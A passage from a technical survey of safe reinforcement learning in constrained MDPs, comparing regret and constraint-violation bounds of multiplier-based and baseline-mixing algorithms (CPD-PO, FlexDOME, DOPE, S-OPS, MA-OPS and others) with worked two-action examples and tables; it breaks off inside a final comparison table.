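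A controller that never requests maintenance earns 2 and has a maintenance score of 0. One that always requests it earns 1.455 in the worst case and scores 0.222. The paper's numerical illustration uses a required score of 1, which no policy can reach, but its formulas show the duality gap for a requirement of 0.111, half the attainable maximum. The best policy that meets this requirement requests maintenance with probability 0.47 and earns 1.700. The dual value is 1.727, the midpoint between the earnings of the two extreme controllers. The curve of best earnings against required maintenance lies below the straight line between its ends, so no multiplier makes the best safe policy maximize the Lagrangian. At a multiplier of about 2.45, the two extreme controllers have the same Lagrangian value, which is higher than that of the best safe policy.

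The averaging argument fails where it replaces a single random choice between two policies with one policy that randomises at each step. A controller that chose once, at random, between always and never requesting maintenance would meet the requirement and earn the full 1.727. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that randomises at each step can reproduce that choice. Here it would have to request maintenance with probability 0.47 if requests succeed a quarter of the time and 0.42 if they succeed three quarters of the time, and the success rate is unknown. The gap therefore depends on which policies are allowed, and Ma and colleagues mention a proof that strong duality does hold for a different class of policies. Uncertain transitions alone do not cause the gap either. OptCMDP also plans over a set of possible transitions, but it uses the same ones for reward and cost, and its problem remains linear.

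A positive gap removes the usual reason to expect a primal-dual method to converge to the best safe policy, though Ma and colleagues note that it does not rule convergence out. Their own algorithm has no multiplier. In each round it checks the worst-case constraints. If one fails by more than a tolerance, the algorithm improves the policy on that constraint alone. Otherwise it works on the reward and records the best acceptable policy so far. They proved that the shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/√T, but only down to a floor proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and the tolerance on the constraints has a similar floor. An earlier version of the proof missed this term, and the error was found in public peer review. In a small grid world, they trained agents on firm ground while allowing for slips. Their method learned a longer route that stayed safe on slippery ground, while a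 comparable method without the worst-case calculation took the shortest path along the obstacles.

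## Proofs that count every unsafe episode

Efroni and colleagues asked whether any fast multiplier method could make the positive violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes T. The question mattered because most safe reinforcement learning with neural networks uses multipliers.

OptAug-CMDP (2023) adapts a classical technique called the augmented Lagrangian and achieves a positive violation of order √T, but it is slow and needs a policy known in advance to be safe. *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) bounds the positive violation without such a policy, but its algorithm can take exponential time. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove a bound on the positive violation for a multiplier method that needs no more computation per episode than the standard one.

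### Damping the swing

Müller and colleagues give the policy and the multiplier what the plain primal-dual method lacks, a pull towards the saddle point. With a single limit, their *regularised* Lagrangian is

L_τ(π, λ) = V(π) − λ ( C(π) − α ) + τ ( Ent(π) + λ²/2 ),

where τ is a small positive number. Ent(π) is the policy's *entropy*, the expected sum of ln(1/π(a | s)) over the steps of an episode, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The agent maximises L_τ, so the entropy term rewards it for staying random. The multiplier minimises L_τ, so the squared term holds λ down. Together they make the problem strictly curved in both variables (for the policy, the curvature is in its occupancy measure), which leaves exactly one saddle point.

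The two updates change very little:

- Policy: add τ ln(1/π(a | s)) to the penalised reward, then apply the usual exponential update.
- Multiplier: multiply λ by 1 − ητ before adding η times the excess cost, then apply the cap.

In the two-action task, the policy update is simplest in terms of the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is again the probability of the risky action. Each episode multiplies the log-odds by 1 − ητ and then adds η(1 − 0.8λ). With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, a small swing around the saddle point halves about every 75 episodes, whereas without the extra terms it never dies down.

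Because damping shrinks the multiplier in every episode, the multiplier can stay positive only if the agent keeps violating the constraint. At equilibrium, the cost exceeds the limit by exactly τλ. With τ = 0.1, the two-action task settles at x ≈ 0.65 and λ ≈ 1.17, where the cost is 0.117 over the limit in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the positive violation totals roughly 130, which is no better than the plain method.

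A smaller τ reduces the offset but weakens the damping. With τ = 0.01 the resting policy is only 0.0125 over the limit, but a swing takes about 3,500 episodes to halve. Each update also overshoots a little, and if the step size η were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the overshoot would outweigh the damping and the swing would grow.

### Where the exponent 0.93 comes from

Müller and colleagues track a distance Φ from the current policy-multiplier pair to the regularised saddle point. Φ is half the squared error in the multipliers plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. When the costs are known, Φ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ each round, down to a floor proportional to η/τ. During learning, errors in the estimated costs and transitions raise the floor.

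They then bound the excess cost of any policy by

H^(3/2) √(2Φ) + τ λ_max + ( H²/ρ + τ H ln A ) / λ_max,

where λ_max is the cap on the multiplier and A is the number of actions. The last term is unusual. The textbook argument that a near-saddle point has a small violation fails for regularised saddle points when there are several limits. Müller and colleagues got round this by raising the cap, which makes the last term small but the middle one large.

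The best compromise they found is τ = T^(−1/7), a step size proportional to T^(−5/7), and a cap of (H/ρ)T^(1/14). All three terms are then of order T^(−1/14), once the first includes the estimation errors. Summing over T episodes gives T^(13/14), which they round to T^0.93. The bound covers both the positive violation and the positive regret, which is the sum of reward shortfalls with no credit for episodes that earned more than the best safe policy.

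This rate is very slow. For a million episodes the prescribed τ is 0.14, and the two-action task would settle 0.15 over the limit. That is more than the plain method's average positive violation of about 0.13 per episode. The proof shows that the offset vanishes as T grows, but its settings are impractical for a run of that length.

The proof also gives *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy, which engineers usually keep, comes close to the best safe policy in both reward and cost. Ding and colleagues (2023) had proved this for a single limit in a known environment, using a policy update that takes more computation. Müller and colleagues extended the result to several limits and to environments the agent must learn. With known costs, their bound on the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum grows like ε^(−10). For ε = 0.1, that is ten billion rounds, ignoring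 constants.

### The swing in simulation

To see whether the problem occurs outside constructed examples, Müller and colleagues generated a random task with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They set each safety score to one minus the reward, plus a little noise, so that high-reward actions tended to be unsafe. If they had drawn the rewards and safety scores independently, the two vectors would have been nearly unrelated because they have so many entries, and an agent could have satisfied the limit without giving up much reward. They tried six settings of the tuning parameters for each algorithm, kept the best and averaged five runs.

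The plain primal-dual method kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the regularised method oscillated at first and then settled near the best safe policy. The plain method looked better on the signed measures. Its signed regret could fall below zero because its policies were, on average, unsafe and earned more reward than the best safe one. A larger step size made the plain method oscillate faster but not less widely, and only τ changed the size of the oscillations.

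These plots used values of η, τ and the exploration bonus chosen by experiment. Müller and colleagues report that it takes many episodes to see any benefit with the values from the theorem. The simulation therefore supports the idea of damping but does not test the T^0.93 rate. It also covers only one small random task with one limit, so it is weak evidence of how often real tasks produce such swings.

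Later regularised methods improved the exponent. UOpt-RPGPD, by Kitamura and colleagues (2024), reduced it to 6/7, again with last-iterate convergence.

### Switching the multiplier on and off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) presents CPD-PO, an algorithm that sets each multiplier to either 0 or M = (H + 1)/ρ instead of adjusting it gradually. After each episode, CPD-PO computes an optimistic estimate of the current policy's expected cost. If the estimate is above the limit, it sets the multiplier to M for the next policy update. Otherwise, it sets the multiplier to 0.

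A penalty that jumps like this would disrupt many learning methods. CPD-PO therefore runs PO-DB on the penalised rewards. PO-DB is an existing policy optimisation algorithm that allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes. It guarantees that, over T episodes, the agent's total penalised reward is at most R below that of any fixed policy, where R grows like √T.

When costs are known, a few lines are enough to see why this bounds the positive violation. Write gₜ⁺ for the positive part of the excess cost in episode t. The multiplier is M exactly when there is an excess, so the penalty in episode t is M gₜ⁺. The best safe policy π* never has a net penalty, because its cost is within the limit. Comparing the agent with π* gives

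Σₜ ( V(π*) − V(πₜ) + M gₜ⁺ ) ≤ R.

A policy that breaks the limit can gain at most H/ρ in reward per unit of excess, and M is larger than that by 1/ρ. Every term in the sum is therefore at least gₜ⁺/ρ, which is never negative, so no episode can cancel another. It follows that

Σₜ gₜ⁺ ≤ ρR.

The positive regret is at most R by the same inequality. In the full proof, estimation errors add terms of order √T.

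In the two-action task, M is 5. Suppose the agent knows the costs and uses the simple exponential update with η = 0.1, starting from x = 0.5. The log-odds of the risky action rise by 0.1 after each episode within the limit and fall by 0.3 after each unsafe one, so the policy exceeds the limit by 0.02 in one of every four episodes. Over 1,000 episodes the positive violation is 5, compared with about 130 for the plain method with the same step size. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the exponential update's violation to 0.5 but does not reduce the plain method's violation per episode.

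CPD-PO matches the √T rate of linear programming for both regret and positive violation, and it computes the policy state by state instead of solving a large program. It has three drawbacks compared with linear programming.

The user must supply the Slater margin ρ before training starts, and engineers rarely know it. If they enter too small a value, the argument still holds but the regret bound rises in proportion. If they enter too large a value, M may be too low to deter the agent. (The settings in Müller and colleagues' theorem also depend on ρ.)

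The policy also may never converge. In the example, it keeps crossing the limit by an amount that depends on the step size, and there is no proof that the final policy is close to the best safe one.

The constants are also enormous. The violation bound is of order

H³ m |X| √(AT) + H⁵ m,

where m is the number of limits and |X| counts each state separately for every step at which it can occur. For the task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, |X| is 2,000, so the leading term is 32 million times √T. By the same reckoning that gave just under a million episodes for OptCMDP, this bound is uninformative until training has run for about 2.6 trillion.

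OMDPD, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), also has √T bounds on regret and positive violation. It doesn't require a positive Slater margin and allows the costs to change adversarially between episodes, but it too lacks a guarantee for the last policy.

### A margin that shrinks

With √T, the total violation still grows without end. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* had already shown how to keep the positive violation nearly constant, but its algorithm solves a convex program in every episode. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, obtained a nearly constant positive violation with a multiplier method, along with last-iterate convergence. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims below the limit by a *safety margin* κₜ that shrinks during training. In episode t it does the following:

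1. Update the estimates, taking optimistic values for rewards and costs and the plain observed frequencies for transition probabilities.
2. Evaluate the current policy under these estimates.
3. Apply the regularised policy update with step size ηₜ = t^(−5/6) and regularisation τₜ = t^(−1/6).
4. Apply the regularised multiplier update as if the limit were α − κₜ, with a fixed cap of 4H/ρ.
5. Run the policy for one episode and record what the agent observed.

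The two-action task shows how the margin and the regularisation work together. With τ fixed at 0.1, the damped method settled 0.117 over the limit because only a continual violation could keep the multiplier from shrinking. If the agent aims at 0.5 − 0.125 instead, cost above that lower target sustains the multiplier, and the method settles at the exact optimum, x = 0.5 and λ = 1.25. The agent still exceeds the limit on the way there, but the total positive violation levels off, at about 20 when η is 0.1.

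In general, the excess cost in episode t is at most

max{ 0, H^(3/2) √(2Φₜ) + (4H/ρ) τₜ − κₜ },

where Φₜ is again the distance from the regularised saddle point. The margin has to be at least as large as the two error terms in *every* episode. Earlier methods for the signed violation also used margins, but there it was enough for the sum of the margins to exceed the sum of the errors. Suppose the margin is 0.01 throughout and the error alternates between 0.02 and 0. Over 1,000 episodes both sums are 10, so the signed violation is zero. But the agent exceeds the limit by 0.01 in 500 episodes, and the positive violation is 5.

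Zuo and colleagues therefore compared the margin with each source of error separately. Since ηₜτₜ = 1/t, the influence of the starting policy on √Φₜ falls like exp(−½ ln t) = t^(−1/2). The error from taking finite steps falls like t^(−1/3). The error from estimated costs and transitions and the offset from regularisation both fall more slowly, like t^(−1/6). A margin that also falls like t^(−1/6), with a large enough constant and a logarithmic factor, eventually covers all four. From then on the policy meets the limit, so the total violation stops growing.

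The margin also determines the regret. To stay κₜ below the limit, one can mix the best safe policy with the policy that has the largest Slater margin, giving the latter a weight of κₜ/ρ. This lowers the reward by at most Hκₜ/ρ. The sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes is about 1.2 T^(5/6), so the regret is of order T^(5/6), again with no offsetting between episodes. Zuo and colleagues report that other decay rates in the same framework would not reduce it to √T. An agent with this guarantee takes longer to reach the full reward than one trained with CPD-PO, which is a reasonable tradeoff where violations are serious.

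The proof of last-iterate convergence uses suitable fixed values for the step size, τ and the margin. After on the order of ε^(−4) log(1/ε) iterations, the policy's reward is within order ε of the optimum and its constraint violation is exactly zero.

The "nearly constant" bound includes a long start-up phase. Early in training, the prescribed margin can be so large that no policy meets the tightened limit. The proof counts the maximum violation, H, for each of these episodes, and their number is of order (H³C)³ times a logarithmic factor, where C is another constant that depends on the size of the task. With H = 5 and C as low as 1, that is about two million episodes before the logarithmic factor. For 20 states, 5 actions and a failure probability of 0.01, the prescribed margin would still be about 9 after a million episodes, although the total cost of an episode can't exceed 5.

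Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated tasks with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one limit, built so that reward and safety conflict. They multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to make it less conservative. They compared FlexDOME with the plain primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD over five random seeds, using both a fixed limit and one the agent could observe only through noise. With the noisy limit, only FlexDOME kept its violation near zero in each episode, so its cumulative violation levelled off while the other two methods kept oscillating and accumulating violations. With the fixed limit, FlexDOME was again safer but earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD. When they removed the regularisation, severe oscillations returned.

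That last result is good evidence that a margin alone is not enough. The experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem, because they used a margin one hundred-thousandth of the prescribed size, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also didn't include CPD-PO or OMDPD, so they don't show whether FlexDOME is safer in practice than the methods with a √T bound.

### Large state spaces and limits without slack

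All these multiplier methods keep separate estimates for every state and action. A *linear* CMDP avoids this by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. For the warehouse robot, the features might describe its speed, its load and its distance from the nearest person. The agent then only has to learn how the features combine, however many states there are.

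*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation*, which Peng and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, introduces an algorithm for this setting called APMPO. It is *model-free*, meaning that it does not build a full model of the environment. Its regret and positive violation are both of order √T if some policy stays strictly below the limit, and of order T^(3/4) if none does. In both measures, good episodes cannot offset bad ones. The computation does not grow with the number of states. The proof holds only if the features describe the task exactly, which is a strong assumption for anything as complicated as a warehouse.

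When there is no slack, ρ is zero and the usual bound on the multiplier, H/ρ, is infinite. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, avoid this with an exponentially growing multiplier and a proof that does not use ρ. Their algorithm keeps a running total Z of the estimated positive violations, minus a small allowance in each episode, and sets the multiplier in proportion to e^(γZ), where γ is of order 1/(H√T). They prove that the regret plus e^(γZ) is at most of order √T. Breaking the limit can gain the agent at most H in extra reward per episode, so the regret is at least −HT. Therefore e^(γZ) is at most about HT, and Z is at most ln(HT)/γ, which is of order √T up to a logarithmic factor.

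Yu and colleagues thus obtain √T bounds on both ordinary regret and positive violation without any slack, even if an adversary changes rewards and costs between episodes. But the agent must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, not just their values along its path. They note that a modified version would work with costs observed only along the path, provided the costs come from a fixed distribution.

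For tasks small enough to list every state, two other papers achieve √T bounds without requiring slack. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) does so when costs come from a fixed distribution. *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Roy and Das, 2026) allows adversarial rewards and costs, and its results include bandit feedback with unknown transitions.

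### What the rates amount to

A bound on positive violation, unlike one on signed violation, also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. Every episode that exceeds the safety limit by ε or more adds at least ε to the total violation, so a total of at most B allows at most B/ε such episodes. Müller and colleagues use this to define safety "in most episodes", since the share of episodes that are unsafe by ε or more goes to zero if B grows more slowly than T.

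The table applies this to a run of 1,000,000 episodes with ε = 0.1. It omits constants and logarithms, so its numbers compare the rates but are not forecasts.

| Method | Needs slack below the limit | Regret | Positive violation | Average violation per episode | Most episodes over by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Yes | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | 0.37 | No information |
| UOpt-RPGPD | Yes | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | 0.14 | No information |
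| CPD-PO | Yes | √T | √T | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| OMDPD | No | √T | √T | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| FlexDOME | Yes | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant | 0.000001 | 10 |
| APMPO, with slack | Yes | √T | √T | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| APMPO, without slack | No | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 0.032 | 316,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | No | √T | √T | 0.001 | 10,000 |

"No information" means that the calculated limit on unsafe episodes exceeds the number of episodes in the run. For the first method, that limit is 3.7 million. The warning about constants matters most for FlexDOME, because its bound consists almost entirely of the constant that the table leaves out.

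The count depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, a √T bound allows 100,000 unsafe episodes, a tenth of the run. With ε = 0.001, the bound gives no information.

Müller and colleagues describe a way to make most episodes strictly safe. The agent trains against a slightly tighter limit, so an episode breaks the true limit only if it exceeds the tighter one by more than the difference between them. With a √T bound and a million episodes, tightening the limit by T^(−1/4), about 0.03, leaves at most T^(3/4), or about 32,000, episodes with any violation. With the T^0.93 bound, the same method would tighten the limit by 0.61. No policy in the two-action task could meet that tighter limit, because the safest one is only 0.4 below the true limit.

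Even the best of these rates doesn't show whether a particular episode is safe. A total of 1,000 in the task with 20 steps allows 50 consecutive episodes, at any point in training, in which every step has the maximum cost. These are most likely near the start, when the estimates are poorest, but an observer can't tell from the bound whether the unsafe phase is over. Some of the guarantees also apply only to a run of the planned length. Müller and colleagues set τ, the step size and the cap according to T, so an engineer who stops after a tenth of the episodes has no bound of order T^0.93 for the completed episodes. FlexDOME has less of this problem because its schedules depend mainly on the current episode.

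Müller and colleagues attribute the missing guarantee to the problem, not their algorithm, because an agent without prior knowledge can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Ruling out violations from the first episode onwards requires further assumptions, such as a known baseline policy.

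## Algorithms proved to meet the limit in every episode

An agent with a known baseline policy can stay within the limit from the first episode by repeating the baseline. It then learns little, because the baseline may never visit the states and actions that the best safe policy needs. Algorithms that avoid this problem search optimistically for the policy with the highest reward that the data do not yet rule out, but estimate its cost pessimistically, as the highest that the data allow. If the policy would exceed the limit at that cost, they fall back on the baseline, either for the whole episode or with some probability. The algorithms differ in how they combine these parts, which determines how long the agent stays close to the baseline.

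### Searching only among policies that pass

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave an early proof that an agent can combine zero violation with regret of order √T when it knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities. Earlier work by Zheng and Ratliff required known transition probabilities and proved a weaker regret bound, of order T^(3/4). OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, estimates costs and transitions from averages, then adds an allowance to the cost of each state and action. The allowance is (1 + HS) times a confidence width, where S is the number of states. The 1 covers error in the cost estimate, and the HS covers error in the transitions, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by the width and each such error can affect the cost of up to H later steps.

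Let β be the expected cost of the baseline, so that d = α − β. In each episode OptPess-LP does one of two things:

- If the pessimistic cost of the baseline is at or above the midpoint between β and α, it runs the baseline.
- Otherwise it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most α, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, every policy that passes the test is truly safe. Bounding the regret is harder because the usual argument for optimism requires the best safe policy π* to be among the candidates, and the pessimistic test may exclude it.

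Liu and colleagues solve this with a very large reward bonus, whose size follows from a short calculation. Suppose the cost allowances along the path of π* add up to b. Its estimated cost can be too high by b, and the pessimistic cost adds another b, so the total is at most α + 2b. The baseline, once it has passed its own test, has a pessimistic cost of at most α − d/2. A policy that follows π* with probability γ and the baseline otherwise therefore passes if

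γ · 2b ≤ (1 − γ) · d/2, or equivalently (1 − γ)/γ ≥ 4b/d.

Taking the largest such γ, the mixture loses at most (1 − γ)H in reward compared with π*, which equals γ · 4bH/d. So if the agent adds a bonus of 4H/d times the cost allowance to every reward, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of π*. The policy that the agent actually picks looks better still, and its regret is at most the error in its own estimates, bonus included. That bonus is why 1/d multiplies the regret bound, which is of order

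H³ √(S³AT) / d + H⁵S³A / min{d, d²}.

The second term comes largely from the episodes in which the agent can only run the baseline.

Even a tiny task can require many of these episodes. Suppose the baseline is the cautious action from the two-action task, with a known cost of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5. A new action replaces the risky one, with a reward of 0.8 and a mean cost of 0.4 that is not given to the agent. The best safe policy always takes the new action. For 100,000 episodes and a failure probability of 0.01, OptPess-LP with its printed widths would run the baseline about 1,960 times before the baseline passed the test. These episodes provide information only about the cost of the cautious action, which the agent was given at the start. The pessimistic cost of the untried action is then still about 8.9, because the algorithm does not cap its estimates at 1, and the agent is allowed to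 take that action in only 2.3% of episodes.

### Being optimistic about the transitions as well

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP, which had been published without experiments, and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. They concluded that a reward bonus alone could not offset the pessimism about costs. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic about both rewards and transitions. Like OptCMDP, it solves a linear program that chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities within their confidence intervals, but it uses pessimistic cost estimates.

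It is not obvious that this is safe, because the agent judges its policy in a world that may be kinder than the real one. The proof depends on a second allowance. Let η be the total allowance for errors in the costs along the policy's path, and ε the total allowance for errors in the transitions. The argument has three steps:

1. The program ensures that the estimated cost plus η plus ε is at most α in the favourable world.
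2. The true costs exceed the estimated ones by at most η, so the policy's true cost in the favourable world is at most α − ε.
3. Moving from the favourable world to the real one raises the expected cost by at most ε, so the real expected cost is at most α.

DOPE first runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/d², after which the program has a solution. Its regret is of order H³S√(AT)/d, a factor of √S lower than OptPess-LP's. For the task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and a baseline margin of 1, the opening phase takes 6.4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 640 billion for OptPess-LP.

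The simulations by Bura and colleagues used much smaller tasks. In one, the agent moves around a ring of three states, and each step on which it stays put counts towards a limit of 3 per six-step episode. In another, a wireless base station sends video to a device, using either a fast service that delivers a packet with probability 0.9 or a slow one that does so with probability 0.1. It must keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service on at most half of the ten steps. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP's regret slowed to the √T rate soonest, but it broke the limits heavily, as its theory allows. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke them. On the streaming task, DOPE's regret grew linearly with the number of episodes at first and then slowed to the √T rate, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly when the runs ended.

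This is good evidence that DOPE learns faster than OptPess-LP on small tasks. It is weaker evidence about safety, because zero violation here means that the expected cost of each policy, which a simulator can compute exactly, stayed below the limit. The baselines were also unusually good, because Bura and colleagues used the best policies for a limit one fifth as large, and computing those requires full knowledge of the task. However, they found that the choice of baseline made only a moderate difference to the regret.

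DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), keeps DOPE's structure but uses tighter estimates for the optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. This removes another factor of √H (about 5.5 when episodes have 30 steps) from the regret bound, leaving a leading term of H^2.5 S√(AT)/d. In a simulation with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the limit.

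### Tossing a coin between the baseline and a candidate

OptPess-LP and DOPE run only the baseline until their uncertainty is small enough. S-OPS, introduced by Stradi and colleagues in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoids this waiting phase. It runs an untested policy with positive probability even in the first episode, and chooses that probability so that the average cost stays within the limit.

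S-OPS first picks a candidate policy as if safety during learning did not matter. It takes its previous occupancy measure, shifts it towards actions that have earned more, and then moves it to the nearest occupancy measure that meets the limit under *optimistic* costs. The result may be unsafe. S-OPS then computes a pessimistic cost w for this candidate. (Here w is a cost, no longer a confidence width.) For every state and action, it takes the highest probability of a visit that any plausible transition probabilities allow, multiplies it by the highest plausible cost, adds up the products and cuts the sum off at H. If w is at most α, the candidate runs. Otherwise S-OPS plays the baseline with probability

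λ = (w − α) / (w − β)

and the candidate with probability 1 − λ. In this section λ is this mixing probability and not a multiplier. With several limits, S-OPS computes λ for each limit that the candidate might break and uses the largest.

The proof that this is safe takes two lines. The baseline costs at most β and the candidate at most w, so the expected cost of the episode is at most

λβ + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − β) = w − (w − α) = α.

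S-OPS tosses the coin once, before the episode, and then follows the selected policy for all H steps. This gives the right average whatever the true transition probabilities are. A single policy that randomises at each step could have the same occupancy measure, but the agent would need to know those probabilities to construct it.

In the example with the new action, β is 0.1 and α is 0.5. Before the first trial, the agent must assume that the new action costs 1 every time, so λ = 0.5/0.9 and it plays the baseline in 56% of episodes. If the average of the observed costs is exactly right at 0.4, the later stages look like this:

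| Trials of the new action | Confidence width | Pessimistic cost w | Share of baseline episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 56% |
| 67 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 265 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The widths here are Hoeffding widths at 99% confidence for a single test. The agent needs about 56 baseline episodes in total, spread among its 265 trials. After roughly 320 episodes it takes the new action every time, having earned about 45 fewer units of reward than an agent given the cost from the start. S-OPS itself uses a width that must hold for all actions throughout training. Over 100,000 episodes, that width requires about 6,700 trials and 1,400 baseline episodes. This is still far better than OptPess-LP, which would not have tried the new action even once after 1,900 episodes.

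If the engineers can vouch only for a baseline cost of 0.4, the margin d falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The first share of baseline episodes rises to 83%, and the 56 baseline episodes become about 223, four times as many. The factor of four is exact, because the mixing rule implies that

λ / (1 − λ) = (w − α) / (α − β).

The left side is the average number of baseline episodes per trial of the candidate. For a fixed excess w − α, the right side is inversely proportional to d.

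Stradi and colleagues had proved a regret bound that grows like 1/d² for margins below 1, with order H³|X|√(AT)/d² in total, where |X| again counts each state separately for every step. Their proof assumes the slowest possible rate of exploration, d/H, in every episode, and pays for the small margin twice. Zuo and Stradi used the identity above instead. When the excess w − α is large, the agent explores less often, but each exploration also shrinks the excess, and only the product of the two matters for the regret. The same algorithm then has a bound of order

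H²|X|√(AT)/d + H|X|³A/d.

Unlike DOPE and OptPess-LP, S-OPS has this guarantee even if an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution.

### Looking for a better baseline

A small d hurts for the whole of training under S-OPS, although a much safer policy than the baseline may exist. Zuo and Stradi address this with MA-OPS, which spends the first part of training on a safe search for such a policy and then runs S-OPS with the new baseline. The agent does not need to know the Slater margin ρ. In each round of the search, MA-OPS does the following:

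1. It finds the policy that would have the largest margin under optimistic costs and transitions. That margin, ρ_high, is at least ρ while the confidence bounds hold.
2. If d is at least half of ρ_high, the search ends and the agent keeps its original baseline.
3. Otherwise it evaluates the new policy pessimistically, which gives a margin ρ_low that the policy is sure to have. If ρ_low is at least half of ρ_high, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
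4. If neither condition holds, the agent mixes the policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule until it has run the policy once, and then updates its estimates.

The final baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, and the mixing rule keeps every episode of the search within the limit.

The length of the search follows from the stopping rule. A policy that fails both tests has a gap between ρ_high and ρ_low of more than ρ/2. But the gaps shrink as data accumulate, and Zuo and Stradi prove that after n trials they add up to at most K√n, where K is of order H|X|√A. So nρ/2 < K√n, and n is below 4K²/ρ². The agent also needs baseline episodes to stay safe. Their number per trial is at most the gap divided by d, so their total is of order K√n/d, which is at most 2K²/(dρ). The whole search therefore takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, a number that does not grow with T. The regret over all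 of training is of order

H²|X|√(AT)/ρ + H²|X|³A/(dρ),

or √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) if one keeps only T and the two margins. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe throughout can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

MA-OPS can show that the engineers were too cautious. In the example, the cautious action has a true cost of 0.1, and no policy is safer. If the engineers could guarantee only that its cost was at most 0.4, the search would end after about 150 trials of the cautious action, when the confidence width had fallen to 0.133. ρ_high would then be 0.533 and ρ_low 0.267, so the agent could raise its margin for the same policy from 0.1 to 0.267.

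Whether the search saves more episodes than it takes depends on the starting margin. With the simple widths and averages that are always exactly right, the search takes about 270 episodes and saves about 140 baseline episodes when the agent turns to the new action, so S-OPS alone would have done better. If the engineers could guarantee only 0.49, for a margin of 0.01, the search would take about 1,240 episodes and save about 2,150. The theorem describes how the bounds scale and does not guarantee a gain when the margin is only moderately small.

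### Starting with less information

All these methods need a number for the baseline's cost as well as the policy itself. A company may well have a cautious controller that has worked for years without anyone having measured its expected cost in the units of the limit. Liu and colleagues note that their algorithm can do without this number. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit procedure as part of their work on agents with several conflicting rewards. Their main algorithm uses the same mixing rule as S-OPS. If the baseline's cost is unknown, the agent first runs the baseline and averages the costs, and it stops once the measured distance below the limit is at least three times a confidence width,

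H √( ln(4mT/δ) / 2t ),

where t is the number of episodes so far and m the number of limits. The true margin is then at least two thirds of the measured one. In the two-action task with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, a baseline with a true margin of 0.4 passes after about 490 episodes, and one with a margin of 0.1 after about 7,900. These episodes cost reward but not safety, since the baseline is safe whether or not the agent can prove it.

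An agent without a baseline has to accept some violation. CV-OPS, the third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, confines the violation to an opening phase of bounded length. It treats the search for a safe policy as a game between two learning algorithms. One picks policies that keep the cost low, and the other picks the limit that those policies break most. The second is needed only when there is more than one limit. The phase ends when the total observed distance below the limits exceeds twice the sum of the two algorithms' regret bounds plus an allowance for noise. Then, before each baseline episode, CV-OPS randomly draws one of the policies it has played and uses it as the baseline for S-OPS. The estimated margin is at least ρ/2, with high probability.

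The opening phase lasts at most a constant divided by ρ⁴ episodes, and the same bound holds for the positive violation, up to a factor of H. The constant is so large that the bound is at least 190 million episodes for the two-action task with δ = 0.01. An agent that quickly settled on the cautious action could meet the stopping rule much sooner, after about 3,700 episodes at the earliest. But the agent may break the limit at any time until then, and before training, an engineer has only the larger figure for how long the phase could last.

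Liu and colleagues' earlier algorithm for the same situation, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only knowing that some policy has a given cost below the limit. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and sets its target below the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√t. Liu and colleagues also prove a constant bound for it, but only on the signed violation.

The next table compares the regret bounds only by how they depend on T, d and ρ, for margins below 1. The last column gives their values, without constants, for a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.4.

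| Algorithm | Known at the start | Rewards may change between episodes | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Baseline and its cost | No | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ | Baseline and its cost | No | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, first analysis | Baseline and its cost | Yes | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
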